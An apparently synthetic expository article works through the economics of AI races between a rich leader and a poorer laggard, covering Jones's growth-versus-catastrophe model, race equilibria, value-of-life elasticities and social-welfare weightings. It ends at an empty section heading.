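# AI races between unequal competitors: equilibrium and socially optimal AI use

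## The question and the basic ideas

In an AI race, several developers, whether companies or states, each gain by pushing artificial intelligence further than their rivals, but all share the risk that the technology ends in catastrophe. Economists describe such races with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. In the simplest models, the competitors are alike. Real competitors differ in wealth, skill and means, and it is not obvious how these differences affect the risks they take. A poor competitor has less to lose from a gamble, but it may also be too far behind for the gamble to be worthwhile.

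Two countries are competing in AI. The leader is rich and has the more capable AI. The laggard starts with less capable AI, and its consumption per head is a quarter of the leader's. Each must decide how much AI to use, given that AI will make people richer if they survive but may kill everyone in both countries. Each country's preferred use is the amount it would choose if it alone decided and feared no rival. The amount that results from the race may be more than either country wanted. The socially optimal use is the amount that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's expected welfare, so it depends on the weights chosen. Any two of these amounts may differ.

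### Growth against survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, boiled the decision down to two rates. AI use, written a, counts years of AI-driven growth. Each unit raises consumption at a growth rate g and adds a hazard σ, the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The baseline values are 10% and 1%. A country that began with consumption c₀ ends up, if it survives, with

c = c₀e^(ga),

and its survival probability, the chance that no catastrophe occurs, is e^(−σa). Ten units multiply consumption by 2.7 and leave a 90% chance of survival. Forty units multiply it by 55 and leave 67%. The hazard is constant, so the fortieth unit is as dangerous as the first for a world that has got that far. Jones also compresses time: all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors consume the same amount for ever after. He calls his hazard values "completely made up", so the baseline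 shows how the forces work and forecasts nothing.

To compare a richer but riskier future with a poorer but safer one, economists use expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is; expected utility multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. Jones gives death a utility of zero, which leaves one term:

expected utility = e^(−σa) · u(c₀e^(ga)).

The results then depend mostly on the shape of u. Under logarithmic utility, u(c) = ū + ln c, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 to utility, whether it takes a person from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death. The value of a year of life, measured in years of one's own consumption, is v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c), where u′(c) is the extra utility per unit of additional consumption. Jones sets ū from American data, in which a year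 of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. In the logarithmic case v(c) equals u(c), so with the leader's consumption set to 1, ū is 6.

Now offer each of the two countries a one-off gamble that doubles its consumption if it survives. The leader should accept any risk of death up to 10.4%, the laggard any risk up to 13.1%. The doubling adds the same utility to both, but life at a quarter of the leader's consumption has a utility of 4.6 instead of 6, so the laggard stakes less. (The figure describes what people would trade for their own survival. It does not measure what their lives are worth to anybody else.)

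Logarithmic utility is the γ = 1 case of utility with constant relative risk aversion. For other values of γ, u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ). The parameter γ sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the utility of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ. Constant relative risk aversion means that a person's willingness to gamble a given share of their consumption, such as a tenth, doesn't depend on their wealth. Their willingness to risk their life does, and strongly once γ is above 1. At γ = 2, with ū reset to 7 so that the leader's year of life is still worth 6, the leader accepts a risk of up to 7.7% for the doubling and the laggard accepts up to 40%.

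The 40% figure is somewhat doubtful because it implies that the laggard's people value a year of life at only three quarters of a year's consumption. Jones notes that values below one make little sense, since a year of life includes that year's consumption. We can be more confident that people with low consumption will be readier to take such gambles. Jones reaches the same conclusion, and his rule for when to stop using AI (when v(c) has risen to g/σ) depends on it.

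### Choosing against a rival

A country with a rival has to consider the rival's use of AI when choosing its own. Its best response is the choice that serves it best given what the rival does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each is a best response to the others, so no country gains by changing its choice alone, though the outcome can still be bad for all of them.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a small game in which two developers each play either safe or unsafe throughout. If both play safe, each gets 59 points. If both play unsafe, each gets 68 points times 1 − p, where p is the chance that unsafe play ends in disaster. If only one plays unsafe, it gets 121.6 times 1 − p and its safe rival gets 5.4. When p is below 51.5%, each developer does best by playing unsafe whatever the other does, so the only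 equilibrium is for both to play unsafe. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, each does best by copying the other, which gives two equilibria, one where both play safe and one where both play unsafe. Above 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to play safe.

Yet both players would be better off with mutual safety once p passes 13%, because 59 then exceeds 68(1 − p). Between 13% and 51.5% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each makes the choice that is best for itself and both end up worse off. Jones has used the same term for the AI laboratories. According to Gilson (2026), he explained that each laboratory believes its slowing down would not change what happens, and that it may be safer than the others anyway.

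In this game, a disaster wipes out only the unsafe player's points. If either player's disaster instead wiped out both players' points, and the two disasters were independent, then against an unsafe rival, safe play would yield 5.4(1 − p) and unsafe play 68(1 − p)². The rival's risk reduces both payoffs by the same factor, so best responses and both thresholds would not change. But mutual safety would be the better outcome for both players from p = 7% upwards, instead of from 13%.

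Economists call a harm of this sort an externality. It falls on others, and the person who causes it doesn't take it into account. When the leader in the two-country case pushes AI one unit further, it adds 1% to the risk for its own people and for the laggard's, but it considers only the risk to its own people.

The usual benchmark for the harm a race does is a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who maximises everyone's joint expected welfare. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) finds a gap between the planner's choice and the race's outcome in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend. If that work slows the growth of capability, rivals in equilibrium do less of it than would be best globally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the actors most worried about a rival's weak safeguards have the strongest incentive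 to race. That conclusion depends on the contest being winner-takes-all, because an actor with less to lose from defeat also gives up less by letting the rival go first.

A race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop developing at any moment. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too, so the firms face a coordination problem. The paper opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused, answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Their answers are consistent with a coordination problem, but they committed neither man to anything,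 since no one had offered such a pause.

### Where the model comes from

Jones studied one decision-maker with no competitor and published the final version of the paper as *The AI Dilemma* in *American Economic Review: Insights* (2024). Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race that teams can win by skimping on safety. Their teams differ in capability but have no wealth to lose. Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, adds Jones's growth and hazard to the 2013 race model and then lets the laggard start out poorer.

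Currie's text is an unreviewed draft, dated 9 February 2026, of what appears to be a bachelor's thesis at the University of Bonn, so none of its results can be accepted without checking. It still contains gaps marked "TODO", and Currie admits to being "not 100% sure" about one key step. The inequality in the laggard's best response is reversed, so that the laggard races exactly when it should give up, but the proofs show the intended direction. Simple arithmetic also confirms that two survival probabilities should be 25% and 67%, not the printed 0.25% and 0.67%.

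### Consumption, capability and budget

"The weaker side" can mean at least three things, and arguments about races often slide from one to another.

A poorer country has less consumption to lose, so it tolerates more risk for the same proportional gain, as the gambles above show. In the two-country case, the laggard's initial consumption, c₂, is 0.25, and its poverty, taken alone, pushes it to race harder. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rely on the same effect in *Existential Risk and Growth*, where a society becomes willing to sacrifice more for safety as it grows richer.

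Capability has the opposite effect, at least when the winner is whoever is further ahead. The capability gap, Δ, is the extra AI use the laggard needs to catch up. Overtaking adds about a 2% chance of catastrophe to the risk the leader has already taken if Δ is 2, and 18% if Δ is 20. In return, the laggard avoids the loss it would suffer under a victorious leader. Currie measures this loss by the enmity b, the share of consumption the loser forfeits because its rival won (0.3 in the baseline). Unless the extra AI use also makes the laggard richer, the benefit of overtaking is no larger when the gap is wide than when it is narrow.

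Chance plays a larger role in some models. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a lead improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. At the assumed level of safety, a laggard that races while the leader pauses has the same odds as if the lead were 0.15 smaller. This makes the laggard the favourite when the lead is 0.1, but has little effect when the lead is 1.

Budget is what a competitor can spend. It depends on a country's totals, while consumption is measured per person. A laggard with four times the leader's population and a quarter of its consumption per head has the same total consumption, so it is as willing to take risks as a poor country but can spend as much as a rich one. A laggard with a small budget may be unable to enter the race, or may have too little money left for safety after paying for speed.

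In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, more resources per firm always bring artificial general intelligence sooner, but whether they raise or lower the chance of doom depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

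The three often occur together, which is one reason people confuse them. Currie at one point links two of them by definition, setting the capability gap Δ equal to the AI-driven growth that would raise the laggard's consumption to the leader's, or about 13.9 for c₂ = 0.25. The assumption is convenient but doesn't always hold. A rich country that neglected AI is far behind in capability without being poor, and a start-up with an excellent model but no money matches the leader's capability while lacking other resources.

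### When the competitor is a firm

A firm does not consume, so the counterpart of consumption is what it would lose if everything ended, namely its cash, the profits it has already secured, and its distance from bankruptcy. Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about a stream of profits, which a disaster would permanently cut to zero. They weigh the proportional rise in profits from going further against the hazard of a disaster. Existing profits therefore make a firm more cautious even if it is not averse to risk as such. Suppose a further step in AI would add $1 billion a year. A firm that already earns $20 billion a year should refuse if the risk of losing everything exceeds 4.8%, while a firm that earns $2 billion should accept a risk of up to 33%. Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same profit function, so this example of unequal firms extends their reasoning and is not one of their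 results.

The comparison between a firm and a poor country is loose for two reasons. First, shareholders can lose no more than their stake. Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and debts of 100, and can take a gamble with even chances of gaining 40 or losing 60. The gamble loses 10 on average. But the owners, whose shares are worth nothing today, keep the 40 if it succeeds and leave the 60 loss to the creditors if it fails, so they gain 20 on average. A poor household gambles because more consumption would benefit it greatly, whereas a firm near bankruptcy may gamble because others bear its losses, even when the gamble destroys value overall. Second, cash gives a firm both more to lose and more to spend.

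The other reason is that the firm does not bear society's loss. American regulators generally value a statistical life at $10 million, as Gilson notes, which puts the cost of a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. If a city of a million people faces that risk, the expected loss is $100 billion. For the owners of a firm worth $10 billion, a 1% chance of losing the whole company is an expected loss of $100 million, a thousandth as much. The owners may live in the city and may care about their own survival, but a government that chooses for its citizens has at least some reason to count all of their deaths, which do not appear in a company's accounts.

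## How wealth changes the AI use a competitor wants

A country that decides alone, with no rival to fear, only has to work out when to stop. Suppose it has already pushed AI some way, and each of its people now consumes c. One more year of AI-driven growth raises consumption by the proportion g, which adds g·c·u′(c) to utility. The same year carries a chance σ of killing everyone, an expected loss of σ·u(c). The country gains by continuing while the first amount exceeds the second, and it should stop when

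g·c·u′(c) = σ·u(c).

Dividing both sides by σ·c·u′(c) gives the stopping rule that Jones derived:

v(c) = g/σ.

At the baseline rates g/σ is 10, so a country should use AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Setting the derivative of e^(−σa)·u(c₀e^(ga)) to zero gives the same rule, because the survival probability multiplies both the gain and the loss and cancels out. The risks a country has already survived therefore do not affect whether it should continue. When γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises with consumption, so there is only one stopping point. If v(c) is above g/σ from the start, the country should not use AI at all.

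Population and patience also don't affect how much AI a country wants to use. Jones writes welfare as N·u(c)/ρ, where N is the number of people and ρ is the rate at which later years count for less. A larger N or a smaller ρ raises the country's possible gains and losses in the same proportion. A country of a billion people therefore wants the same AI use as a country of a million with the same consumption per head.

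### How much a rich country wants

A year of life is initially worth 6 years of consumption to the leader, and this value, v(c), has to reach 10. Under logarithmic utility, v(c) is 6 + ln c, so ln c must rise by 4, which means consumption must grow by a factor of 55. At 10% growth, this takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of catastrophe. For comparison, Jones notes that American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

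With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The leader stops after 4.5 years, having run a 4% risk. With γ = 3, it stops after 2.4 years and a 2% risk. If the hazard is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/σ falls from 10 to 5. This is below the leader's starting v of 6, so the leader wants no AI use under any of the three utility functions. Under log utility, doubling the hazard, a number Jones made up, therefore cuts the leader's AI use from 40 years to none.

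The results for γ = 1 and γ = 2 differ so much because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. It can't exceed ū however rich people become, whereas log utility (γ = 1) has no limit. At γ = 2 the ceiling is 7 and the leader already has 6, so even limitless consumption would justify a risk of at most one in seven. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find the same difference between bounded and unbounded utility in a model of an economy that AI has fully automated. With what they consider realistic risk aversion, a planner would pay large amounts to prevent extinction and might prefer not to build such AI at all if some risk remained. This result fails only if utility is unbounded.

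### The same stopping point from a lower start

Initial consumption does not appear in the stopping rule. Two countries with the same utility function, growth rate and hazard should stop at the same level of consumption, wherever they began. The poorer one has further to go, and the extra use it wants is

ln(1/c₀)/g

years, with the leader's consumption set to 1. For the laggard in the two-country case, which starts at a quarter of the leader's consumption, this is 13.9 years, the time 10% growth takes to quadruple consumption. Those years add a 13% chance of catastrophe for a world that has survived until then.

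The table compares Jones's results for the leader with the results of applying the same rule to the laggard. The percentages are the total risk of catastrophe.

| Hazard and utility | Consumption at which v(c) = g/σ | Leader's preferred use | Laggard's preferred use |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1%, log | 54.6 | 40.0 years (33%) | 53.9 years (42%) |
| σ = 1%, γ = 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 years (4%) | 18.4 years (17%) |
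| σ = 2%, log | 0.37 | none | 3.9 years (7%) |
| σ = 2%, γ = 2 | 0.86 | none | 12.3 years (22%) |

At a hazard of 1%, the laggard wants 13.9 more years of AI use than the leader, whatever the value of γ. The laggard wants about a third more than the leader under log utility and four times as much when γ = 2.

At a hazard of 2% a year, the two countries disagree about whether to use AI at all. The leader refuses any use once the hazard exceeds 1.7%, while the laggard's threshold depends heavily on γ. Under log utility the laggard refuses at 2.2%, so they disagree only within a narrow band. With γ = 2, the laggard would keep using AI until the hazard reached 13.3%.

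A higher γ is supposed to mean more aversion to risk, but in the table it reduces the laggard's preferred use at a 1% hazard and increases it at 2%. This happens because Jones resets ū for each γ so that the leader's year of life is always worth 6. A higher γ makes v(c) steeper around that fixed point, so v(c) is higher for anyone richer than the leader is today and lower for anyone poorer. At a 1% hazard, both countries stop when they are richer than today's leader, so a higher γ makes them stop sooner. At 2%, the laggard stops while it is still poorer than today's leader, so a higher γ makes it stop later.

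Jones gives no figures for a poorer country, but he expects low-income people in the United States, like people in the poorest countries, to be more willing to gamble. People therefore disagree within countries as well as between them, and a country's average consumption may not reliably indicate what its government wants. Jones adds that people with different values of γ will also disagree. Differences in γ can matter more than differences in wealth. At a 1% hazard, a laggard with γ = 2 wants less than half the AI use of a leader with log utility.

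The rule also assumes that AI is a country's only source of growth. An extension of Jones's model gives the country 2% annual growth outside the years of AI use, and in one case this cuts the preferred use from 37 years to 15. Poor countries can sometimes grow much faster than 2% by adopting existing technology from elsewhere. A laggard that is catching up this way gives up less by not using AI, and the 13.9 extra years would then overstate how much more AI use it wants.

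### Whether poorer people value life less

All of this depends on v(c) being lower for poorer people. Economists have measured a similar quantity, the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is the amount a person would pay for a small reduction in the risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction.

Poorer people pay fewer dollars for safety because they have less money, but the wealth effect exists only if they also pay a smaller share of their income. Whether they do depends on the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, rich and poor give up the same share of income for the same reduction in risk. Above 1, the poor give up a smaller share.

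Jones's model implies a definite value. In dollars, a year of life is worth c·v(c), which equals u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1%, u(c) rises by 1/v(c) percent and u′(c) falls by γ percent. If people have equally many years left to live, the elasticity of the VSL is therefore

γ + 1/v(c).

At the leader's level of consumption this comes to 1.17 for log utility and 2.17 for γ = 2.

If the elasticity is a constant η over the range between the leader's consumption and the laggard's, a year of life in the laggard country is worth 6 × 0.25^(η−1) years of its own consumption. That value is 3 for an elasticity of 1.5 and 6 for an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 1, the laggard faces the same trade-off as the leader, so the wealth effect disappears. An elasticity of 0.5 reverses the effect. A year of life is then worth 12 years of consumption to the laggard, which would want no AI use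 at the baseline rates, while the leader would still want some.

The elasticity can be 1 between countries and still differ from 1 within each country over time. If v(c) is 6 in both countries today but rises in each as it grows, both will want the same number of years of AI use, which is 40 with log utility and 4.5 with γ = 2. The laggard will still be consuming less than the leader when they stop.

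Hammitt and Robinson (2011) argue in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* that elasticities well below 1 can't hold for very poor people. They take a VSL of $6.3 million for the United States, where income per head was $46,000 in 2007, and an average income of $1,900 in sub-Saharan Africa. With an elasticity of 0.5, the average person there would pay $130 a year, or 7% of income, to avoid a one in 10,000 risk of death. That seems too much for someone who has to buy food and shelter with so little money and can probably find cheaper ways to stay alive. With an elasticity of 1, the payment would be $26, or 1.4% of income, the same share as in the United States.

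The measurements they review are less consistent. Surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety mostly gave elasticities of 0.1 to 0.4 in rich countries, while two Chinese surveys gave about 0.1 and 1.4. Reviews that pooled studies of the extra wages workers earn in dangerous jobs mostly gave 0.4 to 1. Studies that followed one country as it grew richer gave much higher figures, 1.5 to 1.7 for the United States and 2 to 3 for Taiwan, though a later reanalysis of the Taiwanese data that accounted for workers choosing their jobs lowered the estimate to between two-thirds and 1. A comparison of Mexico with the United States gave 1.4 to 2.0, assuming that income explained the whole difference.

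Hammitt and Robinson reconcile some of these results by suggesting that the elasticity falls as people get richer. One study they cite found an elasticity of 2.24 for American workers near the bottom of the wage distribution and 1.23 for those near the top. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) found the same pattern in surveys from many countries, but with lower elasticities of about 1.0 for poorer countries and 0.55 for richer ones. By those figures, the wealth effect is absent among poor countries and reversed among rich ones.

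The largest recent body of evidence is in *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, a chapter of a 2025 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It uses 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries. Its main elasticities are between 1.0 and 1.1, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.6 for the simplest model. In separate regressions, the elasticities range from 1.16 to 2.14 for low- and middle-income countries and from −0.6 to 1.5 for high-income countries. Jones's stopping rule depends on how the value changes as a country grows richer, but the data contain too few long series from single countries to show this.

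The OECD's companion chapter, *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, sets a default elasticity of 1 and recommends also testing results with 1.5 for poorer countries and 0.5 for richer ones. The choice matters a good deal for very poor and very rich countries. Tanzania's VSL, for example, is about $240,000 with an elasticity of 1 and $127,000 with 1.5.

A wealth effect between a rich country and a poor or middle-income one is therefore plausible, but probably smaller than γ = 2 implies. Between two rich countries, even its direction is uncertain. Hammitt and Robinson report that the VSL in middle-income countries is mostly 60 to 200 times annual earnings. Their American figures give a VSL of 137 times income per head, well inside that range, though income per head and earnings are not quite the same.

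An elasticity of 1.5 at the leader's income corresponds to γ = 4/3, a reasonable intermediate case. At a hazard of 1%, the leader then wants 11 years of AI use and the laggard wants 24.9. At 2%, the leader wants none and the laggard wants 10.3 years. With the OECD's central estimates, γ would be slightly below 1. Utility would then have no upper limit, and a large enough gain in consumption would justify almost any risk, an implication Jones calls unappealing. Hammitt and Robinson note that studies of financial decisions usually find values of γ above 1, so the two kinds of evidence disagree.

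These studies measure what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves, at work or on the road, not what they would pay to avoid extinction. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way, but he acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse. If they do, both countries will want less AI use than the rule gives, but we can't tell from the VSL studies whether the poorer country's reduction would be larger or smaller than the richer country's.

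Opinion polls about AI are weaker evidence still, because asking whether AI will do more good than harm doesn't separate people's beliefs about AI from their willingness to gamble on it. People in emerging economies often sound more enthusiastic about AI in international polls than people in rich countries, as the wealth effect would predict. But their enthusiasm may reflect optimism about g and σ rather than risk tolerance, which depends on v(c). If two equally rich countries have log utility and the same v(c) of 6, one that believes the hazard is 1% will want 40 years of AI use, while one that believes it is 2% will want none.

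A useful poll would specify the odds and the prize, for instance by asking what risk of death people would accept to double their consumption. Under log utility, the leader's and the laggard's answers should differ by less than three percentage points. Few polls could detect a difference that small, because most people are bad at answering questions about probabilities.

### Where the formula breaks down

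At very low consumption, v(c) is negative, which means that death is an improvement in the model. With γ = 2, this happens below one-seventh of the leader's consumption, or about $5,700 a year if the leader is the United States. With γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,000, which is above the laggard's $10,000. With log utility, it is about $100. Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries, which implies consumption of about $800 a year in the poorest countries. At that level, v(c) is positive only with log utility, and the formula no longer makes sense with γ = 2 or 3.

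Hammitt and Robinson recommend that analysts never set the VSL below the value of a person's future consumption, which in Jones's terms means keeping v(c) at 1 or above. For the laggard with γ = 2, this raises v(c) from 0.75 to 1. Its preferred use at a 1% hazard stays at 18.4 years, because it should keep using AI while v(c) is below 10, and the correction changes v(c) only in the first few years of growth. The highest hazard at which it would use AI falls from 13.3% to 10%. So this defect has little effect on the preferred uses in the table, but it does affect any calculation that relies on how good or bad the laggard's life is at the start.

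Jones's other exception concerns AI that lengthens life. His second model treats AI as a one-time gamble. Without AI, a country grows at 2% a year and its people have a 1% annual death rate, so their life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, it grows at 10% a year if it survives. At γ = 2, the leader accepts an extinction risk of up to 4.9% for the faster growth alone. If AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years, the leader accepts up to 29%. The leader accepts more risk for longer lives because extra consumption loses value as people get richer, while extra years of life are the same kind of good as the years at risk.

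Longer lives also make the maximum risks that rich and poor competitors would accept more similar. Applying Jones's formula to the laggard at γ = 2 gives a maximum of 21% if AI only speeds up growth and 42% if it halves the death rate as well. The laggard's maximum is more than four times the leader's in the first case and 1.5 times in the second. At γ = 4/3, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.2.

Jones also considers an extreme case in which AI delivers unlimited consumption at once. Patience cancels out of the simple rule, but it matters a great deal in this case. With γ = 2, reducing the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health. If AI halves the death rate, the same reduction raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because a patient government puts great weight on the additional years people would live. A rich leader's caution may therefore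 depend less on its wealth than on how much its government expects AI to improve medicine. A poorer country often has a higher death rate, and halving a higher rate saves more lives, so medical progress could restore some of the difference in caution between the two.

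## What is socially optimal when competitors are unequal

If both countries in the example consumed as much as the leader, both would want 40 years of AI use under log utility, and 40 would be the social optimum whatever weight each country received. When their consumption differs, the social optimum depends on those weights, which Currie doesn't specify. The draft gives a separate "social optimum" for each level of initial consumption, here 40 years for the leader and 53.9 for the laggard. These are the amounts each country would prefer, and neither is optimal for the two together.

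A race can make even identical countries unequal. With enmity of 0.3, the loser forfeits 30% of its consumption, so it would prefer 43.6 years of AI use. If nobody can prevent that loss, the social optimum with both countries weighted equally is 41.8 years, slightly more than Currie's benchmark of 40.

In what follows, the two countries have equal populations, but one has consumption of 1 and the other 0.25. They are not in a race, and one decision covers both. Growth and hazard are at their baseline rates.

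### Counting heads

The simplest planner adds up everyone's expected utility and gives each person the same weight. Under log utility, people start with 6 in the leader and 4.61 in the laggard, an average of 5.31. Each year of AI use adds 0.1 to the average and puts 1% of it at risk, so the planner stops when the average reaches 10:

5.31 + 0.1a = 10, so a = 46.9 years.

This is the average of the two preferred uses, and it carries a 37% risk of catastrophe. If the laggard had four times the leader's population, the average would be 51.1 years.

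With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. At the start, 1/c is 1 in the leader and 4 in the laggard, so the planner maximises

e^(−0.01a) · (7 − 2.5e^(−0.1a)),

which gives 13.7 years. That is closer to the laggard's 18.4 than to the leader's 4.5, because the first year of growth adds about four times as much utility in the laggard as in the leader.

In both cases, the planner behaves like a single country whose consumption, if everyone had it, would produce today's average utility. That consumption level is 0.5 under log utility and 0.4 with γ = 2. The optimum therefore exceeds the leader's preferred use by ln(1/0.5)/0.1 = 6.9 years under log utility and ln(1/0.4)/0.1 = 9.2 years with γ = 2.

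The best-known argument for adding up utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, which *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) calls the seminal work on combining preferences under risk. If every individual and the planner maximise expected utility, and the planner respects any preference that everyone shares (the Pareto principle), then the planner must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights. Doubling the laggard's utility function would change the sum without changing any of the laggard's choices. To justify equal weights, one also has to assume that a given level of consumption does a person the same amount of good in either country.

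Equal weights don't make all lives count equally. The death of one of the leader's people lowers the planner's objective by 6, while the death of one of the laggard's people lowers it by 4.61 under log utility and by 3 with γ = 2. Rescaling utility so that every present life counts the same raises the optimum to 47.8 years under log utility and 15.5 years with γ = 2.

Another old objection is Robert Nozick's utility monster, which *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (2021) describes as an agent who gains so much from resources that it dominates the planner's choices. With γ = 2, the laggard slightly resembles such an agent. Since nobody can observe utility directly, a government that wanted more AI use would also have a reason to exaggerate how much growth would benefit its people.

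### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, beyond any extra utility that person gets from it. A planner can apply this view to people's prospects before the outcome is known, or to the lives they end up with. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2014) examines both versions for policies that reduce the risk of death.

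In the AI case, suppose the planner takes the square root of each person's utility before adding, which gives extra weight to those with less. Applying the square root to expected utilities shifts weight to the laggard and raises the optimum under log utility slightly, from 46.9 to 47.2 years. Applying it to final outcomes reduces the optimum to zero, because the worst-off people are then those who die in a catastrophe, and giving them priority means avoiding the risk. With γ = 2, the optimum is 13.9 years in the first case and 8.0 in the second. The square root is an arbitrary choice, but the example shows that concern for the poor doesn't automatically favour more AI use.

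Like standard cost-benefit analysis, neither version treats a shared catastrophe as worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. A planner who thinks extinction is worse would also have to adjust total welfare so that losses count for more the lower the total falls. According to a summary of the same research on the blog Healthcare Economist, only welfare functions with such an adjustment are averse to catastrophe. The summary also reports evidence that the public does not want regulators to value lives more highly when the risk is catastrophic.

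A planner who cares only about the prospects of the worst-off group adopts the laggard's preferred AI use. *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents* reaches the opposite result, in which a planner with extreme aversion to inequality follows the preferences of the most risk-averse person. The people in that paper differ in their attitude to risk. Our two countries have the same attitude to risk but differ in wealth, so the worst-off group is also the less cautious one.

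### Weighting by willingness to pay

Cost-benefit analysis measures gains and losses by what people would pay for them. For each further year of AI use, the analyst adds up what everyone would pay for the growth and subtracts what everyone would pay to avoid the hazard. Under log utility, a unit of utility is worth four times as much money to the leader's people as to the laggard's, since they consume four times as much. The leader therefore gets four-fifths of the weight:

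0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 53.9 = 42.8 years.

With γ = 2, the ratio is 16 to 1 and the optimum is 6.1 years.

This method is attractive because it avoids comparing one person's utility with another's. If the total is positive, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. But they don't have to, and without compensation the rich count for more just because they are rich. Adler and his co-authors show that rankings based on the value of a statistical life can differ from those of other welfare frameworks, so an analyst who uses willingness to pay is making a moral choice too.

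Willingness to pay is also a doubtful measure of extinction risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop a particle collider in court, multiplies a value of $5 million per life by a world population of six billion to get a loss of $30 quadrillion. It rejects Richard Posner's practice of adjusting the value of a life for the probability of losing it. A constant value per life is a good approximation for small risks but fails for large ones, because the compensation people need grows much faster than the risk. Under log utility, the leader's people would accept a 1% risk of death in return for 6% more consumption, but for a 33% risk they would need about 19 times their current consumption.

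With γ = 2, no amount of money would compensate the leader's people once the total risk reached about 14%, which happens after about 15 years of AI use. For the laggard's people, the limit is 57%. Willingness to pay can therefore help decide whether to continue for one more year, but it may not give a finite value for the whole gamble.

Even modest risks imply payments that people could not easily afford. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth more than a year's GDP per head. A uniform price per life, like the one in *The Black Hole Case*, also no longer matches what people would actually pay. It values the lives of the laggard's people much more highly than their own spending would imply. Many will find this fairer, but it gives up the main argument for using willingness to pay.

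### If the countries could share first

So far the planner has been able to choose only the amount of AI use. If it could also divide consumption equally, at no cost, everyone would have 0.625. By the shortcut above, the optimum would then exceed the leader's preferred use by ln(1/0.625)/0.1 = 4.7 years. The optimum would be 44.7 years under log utility, down from 46.9, and 9.2 years with γ = 2, down from 13.7.

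The case for risky growth therefore depends partly on the absence of transfers. With γ = 2, sharing equally and using no AI would raise average utility from 4.5 to 5.4. The best use of AI without sharing raises expected utility to 5.55, with a 13% risk of killing everyone. Sharing achieves 86% of that gain without the risk. Under log utility it achieves only 24%, because the value of further growth is unlimited and matters more than distribution.

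No rich country is likely to give up 37.5% of its consumption. A transfer of a tenth would still lower the optimum about half as much, to 45.8 or 11.4 years. Whether rivals would agree to such payments is a separate question.

| Whose welfare counts, and how | Log utility | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's people only | 40.0 years (33%) | 4.5 years (4%) |
| Willingness to pay | 42.8 years (35%) | 6.1 years (6%) |
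| Equal weights, after sharing equally | 44.7 years (36%) | 9.2 years (9%) |
| Equal weights | 46.9 years (37%) | 13.7 years (13%) |
| Every present life equal | 47.8 years (38%) | 15.5 years (14%) |
| Laggard's people only | 53.9 years (42%) | 18.4 years (17%) |
| Priority by final outcomes | none | 8.0 years (8%) |

The percentages are the total risk of catastrophe.

### Outsiders

Most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe live in countries that take no part in the race. The example can be extended with a third country that has the same population as each of the others and the laggard's consumption. If its people bear the hazard but gain nothing from AI, the head-count optimum falls from 46.9 to 23.9 years under log utility, and from 13.7 to 11.7 years with γ = 2. Under log utility, the optimum falls to zero once the people in such outside countries slightly outnumber those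 in the two competing countries combined. The United States and China together have only about a fifth of the world's population.

But if the outsiders share fully in the growth, they become a second laggard and the optimum rises to 49.2 or 15.5 years. Under log utility, including them lowers the optimum unless their consumption grows by at least about 8.7% per year of AI use, almost as fast as the competitors'. With γ = 2, growth of about 1% is enough, because poor people then gain a lot from a small increase in consumption.

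In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper on when to launch advanced AI, one commenter says that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries and give little weight to people who might exist in future millennia.

### Future generations

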